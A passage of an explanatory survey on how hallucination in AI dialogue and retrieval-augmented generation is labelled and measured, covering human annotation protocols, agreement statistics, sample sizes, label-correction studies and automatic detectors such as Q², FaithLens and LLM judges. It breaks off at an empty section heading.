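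The labelling had two stages. In the first, two linguistics students discussed the task at length with the researchers, wrote out their reasons for 50 labels, and then labelled 200 human replies from each dataset. In the second, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, labelled 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The researchers chose this dataset because its passages are short, at about 27 words compared with 215 and 300 in the others. Workers had to pass a 14-question test and a small trial round. Only four did the main work, which the researchers checked every day.

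The students found hallucinations in 62% of the Wizard of Wikipedia replies, and the crowdworkers found them in 74.4%. A 12-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce with a random sample of 200, so the two groups probably used different criteria for what counts as a hallucination.

Annotators may also know things that the passage does not mention. The guidelines in *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) tell them to ignore this background knowledge and consider only the information the bot received. In one example, the passage calls coffee slightly acidic and the bot calls it very acidic. The reply is inconsistent, whatever the annotator believes about coffee. A reply that adds a true fact missing from the passage is also labeled inconsistent.

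The same guidelines tell annotators to skip any response that is unclear or incoherent, and any consistent response that is only chit-chat. The researchers built the set to test an automatic score, and these exclusions leave it with few responses that have nothing to check. Three of the paper's authors labelled the responses themselves. They presumably understood their own definition well, but hired annotators might apply it differently.

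### Marking the exact words

In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked the exact span of words containing each error. A label for a whole response would not show where the error is. Six models each responded to the same 2,965 inputs, giving 17,790 responses, in which annotators marked 14,289 spans. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages, described restaurants and bars using structured data and customer reviews, or summarised news articles. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public dataset its authors know of for retrieval-augmented generation that has human labels this fine.

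Each span has one of four types. "Conflict" is a contradiction, and "baseless information" is an unsupported addition.

| Type | Supplied context | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The restaurant's data lists reservations as "false". | It takes reservations. |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer says the restaurant is crowded all the time. | It is in a crowded area. |
| Evident baseless information | The data lists takeout as "true". | It offers takeout and delivery. |
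| Subtle baseless information | A recipe says to stir in onions. | Stir in cooked onions. |

The line between evident and subtle is not always clear. In another example, a reviewer praises a bar's happy hour, and the model adds that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. Niu and colleagues call this subtle, though the hours seem as clearly invented as the delivery service.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or related fields and earned $25 an hour. Each page showed the context and all six responses. This reverses the Trento design and makes annotators more likely to compare responses, but it spares them from rereading a context that averages 381 words. Two people labelled every response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time at the response level and 78.8% at the span level.

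Niu and colleagues tagged disputed cases so that users of the data can apply their own standard. One tag marks 1,928 spans that may be true although the context does not mention them. Another marks 1,642 spans in which a model treated an empty data field as a "no". Excluding this second group can change how models compare. In the restaurant task, annotators marked 354 spans in GPT-4's responses and 384 in those of GPT-3.5, an older model. Empty fields accounted for 209 of GPT-4's spans and 69 of GPT-3.5's, so a user who considers that mistake harmless would count 145 spans for GPT-4 and 315 for GPT-3.5.

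### Settling disagreements

Collecting seven votes on every response is expensive. For a third of TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues began with two annotators per sentence and added two more if the first two disagreed. If fewer than three of the four agreed on a label, they added another two. For the rest of the data, they removed the least reliable annotators and collected three votes each time. Annotators also had to highlight only the phrases in the article needed to justify their label, which makes a disputed label easier to check. If two labels seemed equally good, annotators had to choose the stricter one.

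Annotators sometimes disagree because the response is unclear. For the AIS standard, Rashkin and colleagues first ask annotators whether they can understand the response, and show them the source only if they can. They found that annotators judge clarity more strictly without seeing the source. Annotators can also flag broken examples, which are then excluded from the scores.

In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three raters apply this procedure to each answer. The study discards an answer if at least two raters flag it, and counts an answer as attributable only if at least two raters judge it so. If one rater flags an answer and the other two disagree with each other about attribution, the answer therefore counts as not attributable.

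A language model can help decide which labels to recheck. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, used one to recheck the RAGTruth test set. They kept the original label wherever it matched the model's output, after a random check of 70 such cases found more than 98% to be right. Two of the authors independently reviewed the other 1,546 cases, about 58% of the data, and resolved disagreements by discussion. They found 1.68 times more hallucination cases than the original labels had. An earlier relabelling of 408 responses had raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865, so the original annotators seem to have missed many errors.

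*LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models and uses Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model, to label all their responses. In a sample checked for the paper, Qwen's most common mistake was marking text as a hallucination when it was not.

### From labels to a rate

A hallucination rate is a fraction. If $D$ is the set of units that the researchers include, and $h(u)$ is 1 when the label of unit $u$ counts as a hallucination and 0 otherwise, then

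$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u \in D} h(u).$$

The researchers choose the unit, the set $D$ and the labels that count. Eight invented replies to questions about the Eiffel Tower show how much these choices matter. The supplied passage is again "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall."

| Reply | Sentences | Unsupported spans | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | 1 | 0 | Supported |
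| It is 330 metres tall. | 1 | 0 | Supported |
| It opened in 1889. It is 330 metres tall. | 2 | 0 | Supported |
| It opened in 1899 and is 300 metres tall. | 1 | 2 | Fully hallucinated |
| It opened in 1889. Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | 2 | 1 | Partly hallucinated |
| It is 330 metres tall. It opened in 1889. It has three levels. | 3 | 1 | Partly hallucinated |
| Good question! | 1 | 0 | Generic |
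| Happy to help with that! | 1 | 0 | Generic |

Even if the annotators agree on every label, these replies can produce quite different results:

| Measure | All replies | Informative replies only |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with any unsupported span | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Fully hallucinated replies | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Sentences with an unsupported span | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
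| Unsupported spans per reply | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The highest percentage is four times the lowest. A model can lower some of these figures without correcting anything. If it added eight more greetings, the 38% would fall to 19%, while the 50% for informative replies would stay the same. Adding supported sentences to each answer would lower the rate per sentence but not the rate per reply.

Whether partial hallucinations count can change which system looks better. In the study by Dziri and colleagues, 19.7% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia were fully hallucinated and another 42.3% partly so. For CTRL, a model that uses control signals to steer its replies towards the evidence, the figures were 31.0% and 5.0%. The humans did better if only full hallucinations count, but CTRL did much better, at 36% compared with 62%, if partial ones are included.

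Counting hallucinated spans instead of responses also reverses the ranking of two models in RAGTruth. Meta's Llama-2-7B produced hallucinations in 1,832 of its 2,965 responses (62%), and the larger Llama-2-13B did so in 1,677 (57%). But annotators marked 3,302 spans in the smaller model's responses and 3,799 in the larger model's. Niu and colleagues also report the number of spans per 100 words, to allow for length. On the restaurant task, GPT-4 had fewer spans than GPT-3.5 but a higher rate per 100 words (0.27 compared with 0.18), because its descriptions were shorter.

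The measured rate of inconsistency also depends on how the researchers picked the responses. Honovich and colleagues read through the output of two dialogue systems until they had 150 inconsistent replies from each, then collected the same number of consistent ones. For each conversation they picked, they also labelled the other system's reply. In the final set, 34% of one system's replies and 50% of the other's are inconsistent, but these figures largely reflect the quotas. Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the reference answer, so that annotators would find more hallucinations in the same amount of time. The 35% rate of unfaithful responses in TRIVIA+ is therefore probably higher than the same models' rate on ordinary questions.

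## How far human labels can be trusted

Annotators miss some errors and flag some sentences that are fine, yet researchers usually treat human labels as the truth when they compare models or test an automatic score. Many studies also label too few responses to tell two systems apart. A published hallucination rate can therefore mislead even if the definition and the counting are sensible.

### Agreement beyond chance

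Nobody has an answer key for most of these data, so researchers check whether annotators agree with each other. The simplest figure is the percentage of responses that get the same label from two people. It is hard to interpret, because two people who labelled at random would also agree on many responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator flagged responses at random, at their own observed rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

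Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 responses as hallucinations, and they agree on 90.

| | B flags | B does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 5 | 5 |
| A does not flag | 5 | 85 |

By chance, the two annotators would both flag a response 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). So $p_e$ is 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only about 0.44. Nearly all of the 90% agreement comes from the 85 responses that neither annotator flagged. Of the 15 that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on 5. A third annotator who never flagged anything would also agree with each of them 90% of the time, but kappa would be zero.

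The same raw agreement can give a higher kappa when the labels are more evenly spread, because less agreement is expected by chance. *Peerify* (2026), a test set of claims from peer reviews, reports 90.3% agreement between its automated labels and a human consensus, with a kappa of 0.87. Those figures imply a chance agreement of only about 25%.

Kappa falls when hallucinations are rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5% of responses at random, whatever the true label. They agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa is 0.81 if half of the responses contain a hallucination and 0.45 if one in twenty does. The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because half of each annotator's flags would then be wrong. Among 2,000 responses with 100 hallucinations, each annotator would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag another 95.

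Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators. The Trento protocol's pass mark of 0.21 on this measure is only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Mistakes that annotators share

People can also agree on a wrong label. For TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy as well as agreement. Their 18 annotators, all fluent in English, had two rounds of training in which the researchers audited their work and gave feedback on systematic errors. Afterward, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect the task was hard because the supplied text is long, averaging 9,300 characters and sometimes reaching 94,000.

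If mistakes were independent and there were only two possible labels, two people who were each 77% accurate would be right about 92% of the time when they agreed. With the four labels of TRIVIA+, the figure should be higher, because two people who are both wrong would often choose different labels. The observed figure is lower, at 89%, which suggests that several people make the same mistake on some sentences.

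Extra votes help less than they would if raters made independent errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The workers could search the web, so they were checking factuality rather than faithfulness, but voting should work in much the same way. Single ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote over an average of 5.5 ratings was right 80.6% of the time. With independent errors, a majority vote of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time.

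### How many responses a comparison needs

Perfect labels would still leave sampling error. If 4 of 20 responses contain a hallucination, the estimated rate is 20%, but the next 20 responses from the same model might well contain 2 or 7. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

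In this formula, $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of responses and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 4 out of 20, the interval runs from about 8% to 42%. For 40 out of 200, it runs from 15% to 26%. The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable in small samples. If none of 20 responses contains a hallucination, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

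Comparing two systems takes more data. Suppose their true rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a study wants an 80% chance of finding the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

responses from each system.

| True rates | Responses needed per system |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | about 140 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
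| 45% and 55% | about 390 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |

These numbers apply when each system answers its own random set of inputs. If both systems answer the same inputs and tend to fail on the same ones, fewer inputs are needed.

Labelling errors further increase the number of responses needed, because they make the two systems look more alike. If annotators mislabel 23% of responses, equally in both directions, true rates of 20% and 30% will appear as about 34% and 39%. The study would then need about 1,240 responses per system instead of 290.

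Few researchers seem to do this calculation, which is called a power analysis. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed how papers at the main computational linguistics conferences report human evaluations of longer generated text. They read 284 papers in full and used a language model to help analyse more than 1,800 others. None of the 284 used a power analysis to choose the sample size. Among papers that gave a sample size, the median was 170. Even if that meant 170 responses from each system, a study would have only about a 57% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%. With 42 responses per system, the number of dialogues in the original Trento study, the chance is below 20%.

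Only 46% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed reported inter-annotator agreement, and about half included their annotation guidelines. The reviewers gave credit for any mention, so usable information is probably scarcer than these figures suggest. In the review's own coding of yes-or-no questions, coders matched the lead authors 81% of the time, but kappa was only 0.51.

### What annotators miss and over-report

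Some mistakes come from hurried reading. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) examined human judges in a competition for retrieval-augmented systems, who decided whether a cited passage supported each sentence of an answer. One judge found no support for a sentence giving the ages of Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas as 19, although the passage gave the same ages. Judges tended to overlook supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, which makes a faithful sentence look like a hallucination. Occasionally they accepted a sentence that the passage did not support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that these judges were relying on what they already knew about the topic.

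Other mistakes come from judging a long text as a whole. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators apply this rule when they give a summary a single label. The researchers had five open language models label every sentence in four sets of summaries, then checked whether the label for the whole summary correlated better with its lowest sentence score, as the strict rule implies, or with the average.

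The average correlated better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that annotators tend to accept a summary if most of it is right, a tendency they call averaging bias.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. HaluEval is a poor test of annotators because Chen and colleagues list it among the datasets without human-verified labels, and a model wrote its hallucinations on request. In AggreFact-Other, 54% of the sentences the researchers checked by hand were fragments or otherwise unclear. Annotators who tried to apply the strict rule but missed some errors could produce the same pattern.

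The follow-up review is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues looked for summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged a sentence. One of the researchers then compared the flagged sentences with the source.

| Dataset | "Faithful" summaries that all five models questioned | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
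| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

A label for a whole response therefore doesn't guarantee that every sentence in it is sound. The rate of missed errors is less certain, because the samples are small (the Wilson interval for 5 out of 10 is 24% to 76%) and the reviewer labelled only the sentences the models had flagged, knowing which ones those were.

Annotators also label valid inferences as inconsistent. In one example from BEGIN, the dialogue test set, the passage describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the response is "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent", but experts who rechecked it for *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) found that the passage supports the response.

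*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who made one correct and one mistaken objection to the same summary. The source, a news article, reported that 89 of 157 school closures between 2006-07 and 2015-16 were in mainly rural areas. The summary said "almost half" of closures over "the past decade" were rural. The annotator correctly objected to "almost half", since the true share is 57%, but also objected to "the past decade", which the dates support.

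Some disagreements between annotators have no right answer. Suppose an article describes a golfer wearing a green jacket and the summary calls him the winner of the Masters Tournament. Anyone who knows the tournament will accept this, but the article alone does not establish it. Two careful annotators forced to choose between "faithful" and "unfaithful" could keep disagreeing, and more training would not help unless the guidelines settled the point. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) argues that researchers have never properly defined how much common sense a faithful statement may use. Its annotators labelled 2,044 sentences, with separate classes for ambiguous sentences and for those that depend on outside knowledge.

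### Correcting labels with a model's help

People can find many missed errors when a language model picks out the doubtful labels for them, as in the recheck of RAGTruth. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a model propose errors in summaries from an older dataset and then checked the proposals themselves. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had labelled consistent. Two people who labelled 150 examples this way agreed on 88% of them.

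In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to recheck two sets of news summaries. Both models judged every summary and explained each verdict. If the models and the original label did not all agree, the case could go to two human adjudicators.

| | QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 235 | 1,600 |
| Disputed | 41 | 242 |
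| Adjudicated | 41 | 100 |
| Original label overturned | 22 | 78 |
| Changed from consistent to hallucinated | 16 | 56 |
| Changed from hallucinated to consistent | 6 | 22 |

The overturned labels make up 9% of the whole QAGS-C dataset. Most of the changes added a hallucination that the original annotators had not recorded, even though three experts had judged each summary or sentence.

The procedure favoured the models' labels, however. The adjudicators, two of the paper's authors, saw the models' labels and reasons before they decided, and each applied their own definition of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the case was settled by a majority of five labels, made up of the original, one from each model and one from each adjudicator. When the adjudicators were split and the models agreed with each other, the models' label therefore always had a majority.

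Nahum and colleagues hid the labels instead. They had a group of models relabel 160 examples from each of four datasets. Two of the authors then reviewed every example on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They sided with the models in about 46% of these cases, compared with 54% and 78% of the cases that Atasoy and colleagues adjudicated. The two studies used different models and data, so hiding the labels may not explain the whole gap. Even so, many of the label errors are clearly real, because the blind review still found errors in 21% of the labels sampled from BEGIN and 17% of those from Maynez and colleagues' BBC summaries.

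Reviewing only the cases where the models disagree with the original annotators biases the results in the models' favour. Every correction moves a label towards the models' answer, so the models' measured accuracy can only rise. Mistakes that the models and annotators share are never reviewed.

Seeing a model's answer can also change a person's judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. The majority labels overlapped 40% with GPT-4's suggestions when annotators worked without help, and 81% to 87% when they saw the suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its answers were the same. Choosing themes is more subjective than checking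 a date, so suggestions may have less effect on hallucination labels. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that showing every annotator the same suggestion raises agreement, which makes a high kappa weaker evidence that the labels are reliable.

In the TREC competition, human judges matched GPT-4o on 56% of sentences when they worked from scratch and on 72% when they could see its label. The two sets of sentences came from different topics, so seeing the label may not account for all of the increase. Closer agreement with GPT-4o also didn't necessarily make the human labels worse. When another person rechecked a sample of the disagreements from the sentences judged from scratch, they matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original judge 31% of the time.

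Jain and colleagues showed raters different parts of an AI assistant's output on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure. They had high-quality reference labels for these sentences, so they could tell whether the output helped or harmed the raters' accuracy. Unaided raters were right 71.3% of the time on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and 61.5% of the time on sentences it had misjudged. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts reached 86% on the first group but did significantly worse than unaided raters on the second. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence reached 79.3% on the first group and did no worse than unaided raters on the second (64.0%). In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the assistant's full output with its confidence lowered their accuracy.

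AI help therefore both corrects people and misleads them, and which effect is larger depends on what they see and when. The risk of misleading them is greatest if the labels will later be used to grade similar models. Chen and colleagues graded a model-based detector against labels that the same model had produced with a slightly different prompt and no person had checked. The detector appeared to be 93% accurate, but its accuracy against the human labels was 74%.

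Some annotation tools try to limit the influence of a model's suggested labels on annotators. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) shows reviewers the suggested label but makes them select a label themselves instead of approving it. That is probably not enough, since most of Schroeder and colleagues' annotators also had to enter their own choices and still followed the suggestions. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard, in which annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's. This keeps the first label independent, and annotators can still use the model's label to notice something they overlooked.

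## Automatic measures of consistency with the context

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often score responses automatically. Most methods take the knowledge passage and the response as input and return a number from 0 to 1 or a yes-or-no verdict. They range from counting shared words to having a large language model read both texts. Researchers test a method by comparing its output with human labels, so mistakes in those labels limit how accurately they can evaluate it.

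### Word overlap with the passage

The simplest measure, Knowledge F1, counts the words that the response and the knowledge passage have in common. If the response has $|r|$ words, the passage has $|k|$ words and they share $m$, then precision is $m/|r|$, recall is $m/|k|$ and

$$\text{Knowledge F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{|r| + |k|}.$$

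The passage "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and is 330 metres tall" has 11 words. Five possible responses get these scores:

| Response | Words found in the passage | Knowledge F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 and is 330 metres tall. | 10 of 11 | 0.91 |
| The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. | 7 of 7 | 0.78 |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. | 6 of 6 | 0.71 |
| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair. | 6 of 10 | 0.57 |
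| It opened in 1889. | 3 of 4 | 0.40 |

The only response that contradicts the passage gets the highest score, because the wrong date loses it only one matching word. The short, correct answer at the bottom gets the lowest.

The overlap score does carry some information over many responses. Honovich and colleagues computed it for the Wizard of Wikipedia replies they had labelled. For one of their two dialogue systems, consistent replies averaged 0.43 and inconsistent ones 0.30. They also resampled the labelled replies to simulate systems with inconsistency rates between 5% and 25%. The score ranked these systems nearly in the right order, with an average correlation of 0.88.

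But the simulated systems all drew on the same pool of replies, so they did not differ in style the way prompted and fine-tuned models often do. A model that copies whole sentences from the passage will score higher than one that paraphrases, even if both are equally faithful.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to determine whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. It outputs "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". If the passage is the premise and the response is the hypothesis, these labels mean that the passage supports the response, that the response contradicts the passage, or that the response adds unsupported information. The classifier can in principle detect that 1899 conflicts with 1889, a difference that barely changes a count of shared words.

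Honovich and colleagues tested an entailment classifier on 600 replies, half of them inconsistent, and counted neutral predictions as inconsistent. The classifier agreed with the human labels 65.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It wrongly rejected 53% of the consistent replies. Small talk probably explains some of these errors, since no passage entails "I'd love to go there one day".

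The training data also matter, because most classifiers learned from pairs of short sentences that have little in common with a dialogue and its source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on the standard datasets transferred poorly in early attempts to check summaries, and that later researchers trained theirs on fact-checking data instead.

### Asking questions of the response

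Honovich and colleagues designed their own metric, Q², to compare the response with the passage one fact at a time. For the reply "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", it would work like this:

1. A program picks out names and noun phrases in the response, such as "1899".
2. A language model writes a question that has this phrase as its answer, such as "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" A second model then answers the question from the response alone. If it gives a different answer, Q² discards the question. Q² also drops questions about "I" or "you", to avoid checking opinions.
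3. The second model answers the same question from the knowledge passage, or reports that the passage has no answer. Here it should find "1889".
4. Q² compares the two answers. Identical answers score 1, and a missing answer scores 0. For other pairs, an entailment classifier decides between 1 and 0, and if its verdict is neutral, Q² uses the word overlap between the answers.

The final score is the average over all questions. On the same 600 replies, Q² matched the human labels 77.3% of the time. It flagged 87% of the inconsistent replies as inconsistent, but also 32% of the consistent ones. The annotators agreed closely with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.85 on a sample of 100), so noisy labels probably explain few of these errors.

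Some of Q²'s errors come from chat that gets past the filter. In one example, a system replied "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue", and the second part was supported by the passage. But Q² generated the question "What is purple?", and the answer was "my favorite color" in the response and something else in the passage, so a faithful reply received a lower score.

The 600 replies also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the annotators skipped consistent replies that were only chat. In a random sample, about 20% of replies produced no usable question, compared with 6–8% in the labelled set. For such replies, Q² falls back on the plain entailment classifier, so its accuracy in ordinary conversation is probably below 77%.

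Q² can also check a reply against the dialogue history. Honovich and colleagues tested whether it could tell if a speaker's statement was consistent with an earlier statement or a description of that speaker. Q² was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for the entailment classifier.

The Q² score depends on the models used to compute it. Replacing the question-answering model with a smaller one raised the average score for one system's inconsistent replies from 0.24 to 0.29. Q² scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers computed them with the same models.

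### Splitting a response into claims

Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems, has a language model split the response into separate claims and check each one against the retrieved passages. If the passages support $S$ claims, contradict $C$ and do not settle the other $U$, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{S}{S + C + U}.$$

"The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 for the World's Fair" contains two claims, the date and the occasion, and scores 0.5 if the context supports only one of them. Checking each claim shows which part of a response is at fault, but the score, like a rate per sentence, improves if the response adds supported claims, such as the tower's height. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) avoids this with a stricter rule that passes a statement only if all its parts pass.

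Splitting adds a step that can go wrong, since a claim cut out of its sentence may lose a date or the name that "it" refers to. The gain in accuracy also seems small. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split the statements in 12 test sets before ten different detectors checked them. The detectors' average scores changed by −0.2 to +0.5 points out of 100. But many of those statements were already short, so splitting might help more with long answers.

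### Trained detectors

Researchers can also train a model specifically to detect unfaithful statements. AlignScore, an early example with 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven tasks. MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on only 35,000 examples, which a much bigger model had written.

FaithLens, which Si and colleagues released in December 2025, adds a written explanation to each verdict. The researchers started with 52,000 public examples, each consisting of a document, a claim and a label. They had the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 work through each one and explain its verdict, and kept an example only if it passed three checks:

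- DeepSeek's verdict matched the existing label.
- Reading the explanation made a smaller model more confident of the correct label.
- The example, when placed in a prompt, helped the smaller model with at least half of a varied set of other cases.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the examples that passed, then continued with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. FaithLens earned one reward for a correct verdict, another if its explanation led a copy of Llama without this training to the correct verdict, and a third for following the format.

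Across the 12 test sets, which include summaries, retrieval and dialogue, FaithLens reached an average macro-F1 of 86.4. Macro-F1, scaled here from 0 to 100, gives equal weight to how well a detector identifies faithful and hallucinated claims. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, MiniCheck 80.7, AlignScore 75.6 and Llama before training 56.3. FaithLens and GPT-5.2 are best regarded as tied, although GPT-5.2 did better on the RAGTruth part of the data, scoring 89.2 to 86.8. Checking 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

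All these detectors use only the finished text. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) also uses the internal calculations of the model that wrote it. The method traces how much each earlier word contributed to each new word, then adds up these contributions to find which fragments of the passage or the answer a given fragment relied on most. Hallucinated fragments tended to rely more on what the model had just written and less on the passage. A further-trained version of AlignScore then labels each fragment based on its text and its main sources. The method beat earlier ones on RAGTruth and a second dataset, but it requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not provide for their leading models.

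### Language models as judges

The most flexible approach is to ask a general-purpose language model whether the text is consistent with the context. A prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026) gives the model a document and a claim, tells it to use only the facts in the document, and asks for brief reasoning followed by "YES" or "NO". This approach needs no training data, and the instructions can state exactly which additions are acceptable.

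Chen and colleagues tested a judge of this kind, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against the human labels of TRIVIA+. Its accuracy was 74.9%, a modest result given that accepting every response would have scored about 65%. The judge flagged 82% of the unfaithful responses, but 40% of the responses it flagged were faithful. It still did slightly better than a fine-tuned detector and two versions of the judge with more elaborate prompts.

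The wording of the prompt determines what a judge measures. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 900 answers to general-knowledge questions. Annotators judged whether each answer was factually correct, so they did not penalize true details missing from the short reference answer. The researchers then gave seven judges different instructions. Judges told to reject anything beyond the reference answer flagged many correct answers. Asking about factual correctness instead brought the verdicts closer to the human labels for most combinations of judge and answering model.

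Tests of faithfulness carry the opposite risk. A judge asked only whether a response is "accurate" may accept the claim about the World's Fair because it learned the fact in training, even if the supplied context doesn't mention it.

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses judges from three families and reports how often they agree. Using several families reduces the risk of this bias, although the judges can still make the same mistake.

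### How accurate detectors are now

*GauntletScore* (November 2026) reported a score of 79.5 out of 100 on the full test set of LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of claims with source documents. That score is level with the best published system's. The researchers froze their checker before the test and ran each claim once, so they could not tune it to the answers.

FaithLens's score of 86.4 is higher but not comparable, because Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact along with one other dataset. The cleaning dealt with labels that earlier researchers had found to be wrong (6.6%) or ambiguous (9.1%), so some of the apparent errors on the original test are probably errors in the labels. Yu and colleagues make the same point about RAGTruth, where a detector is penalized for finding an error the annotators missed.

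Results also depend heavily on where the hallucinations came from. Chen and colleagues compared six detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations a detector caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | A model wrote them on request | 0.996 |
| TRIVIA+ | Ordinary model answers | 0.694 |
| RAGTruth (question answering) | Ordinary model answers | 0.671 |
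| Dolly | Ordinary model answers | 0.667 |

Hallucinations written on request are evidently much easier to recognise, so near-perfect results on such data mean little. Both the judge and the fine-tuned detector also do worse on long contexts. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 for contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for those over 5,000, and the detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier. Today's judges are probably better, since GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o in Si and colleagues' tests.

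A detector's errors distort hallucination rates just as annotators' errors do. If the true rate is $p$, and the detector flags a share $s$ of the hallucinated responses and a share $f$ of the faithful ones, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p).$$

For the judge on TRIVIA+, $s$ is 0.82, and its published accuracy and precision imply that $f$ is about 0.29. A model that hallucinates in 10% of its responses would appear to do so in 34%, and three out of four flags would be false. A model that hallucinates in 20% would appear to do so in 40%. True rates this low are realistic, since GauntletScore cites rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading companies on a summarisation leaderboard run by the firm Vectara in October 2026.

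Researchers could correct for these errors if $s$ and $f$ were the same for every system, but they may not be. Suppose a fine-tuned model has a chatty style that makes the detector flag 39% of its faithful responses instead of 29%. If both models had a true rate of 10%, the detector would flag 43% of the fine-tuned model's responses and 34% of the other model's. To rule this out, researchers would need to hand-label a sample of responses from each system and measure the detector's errors separately for each.

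### A high score without any context

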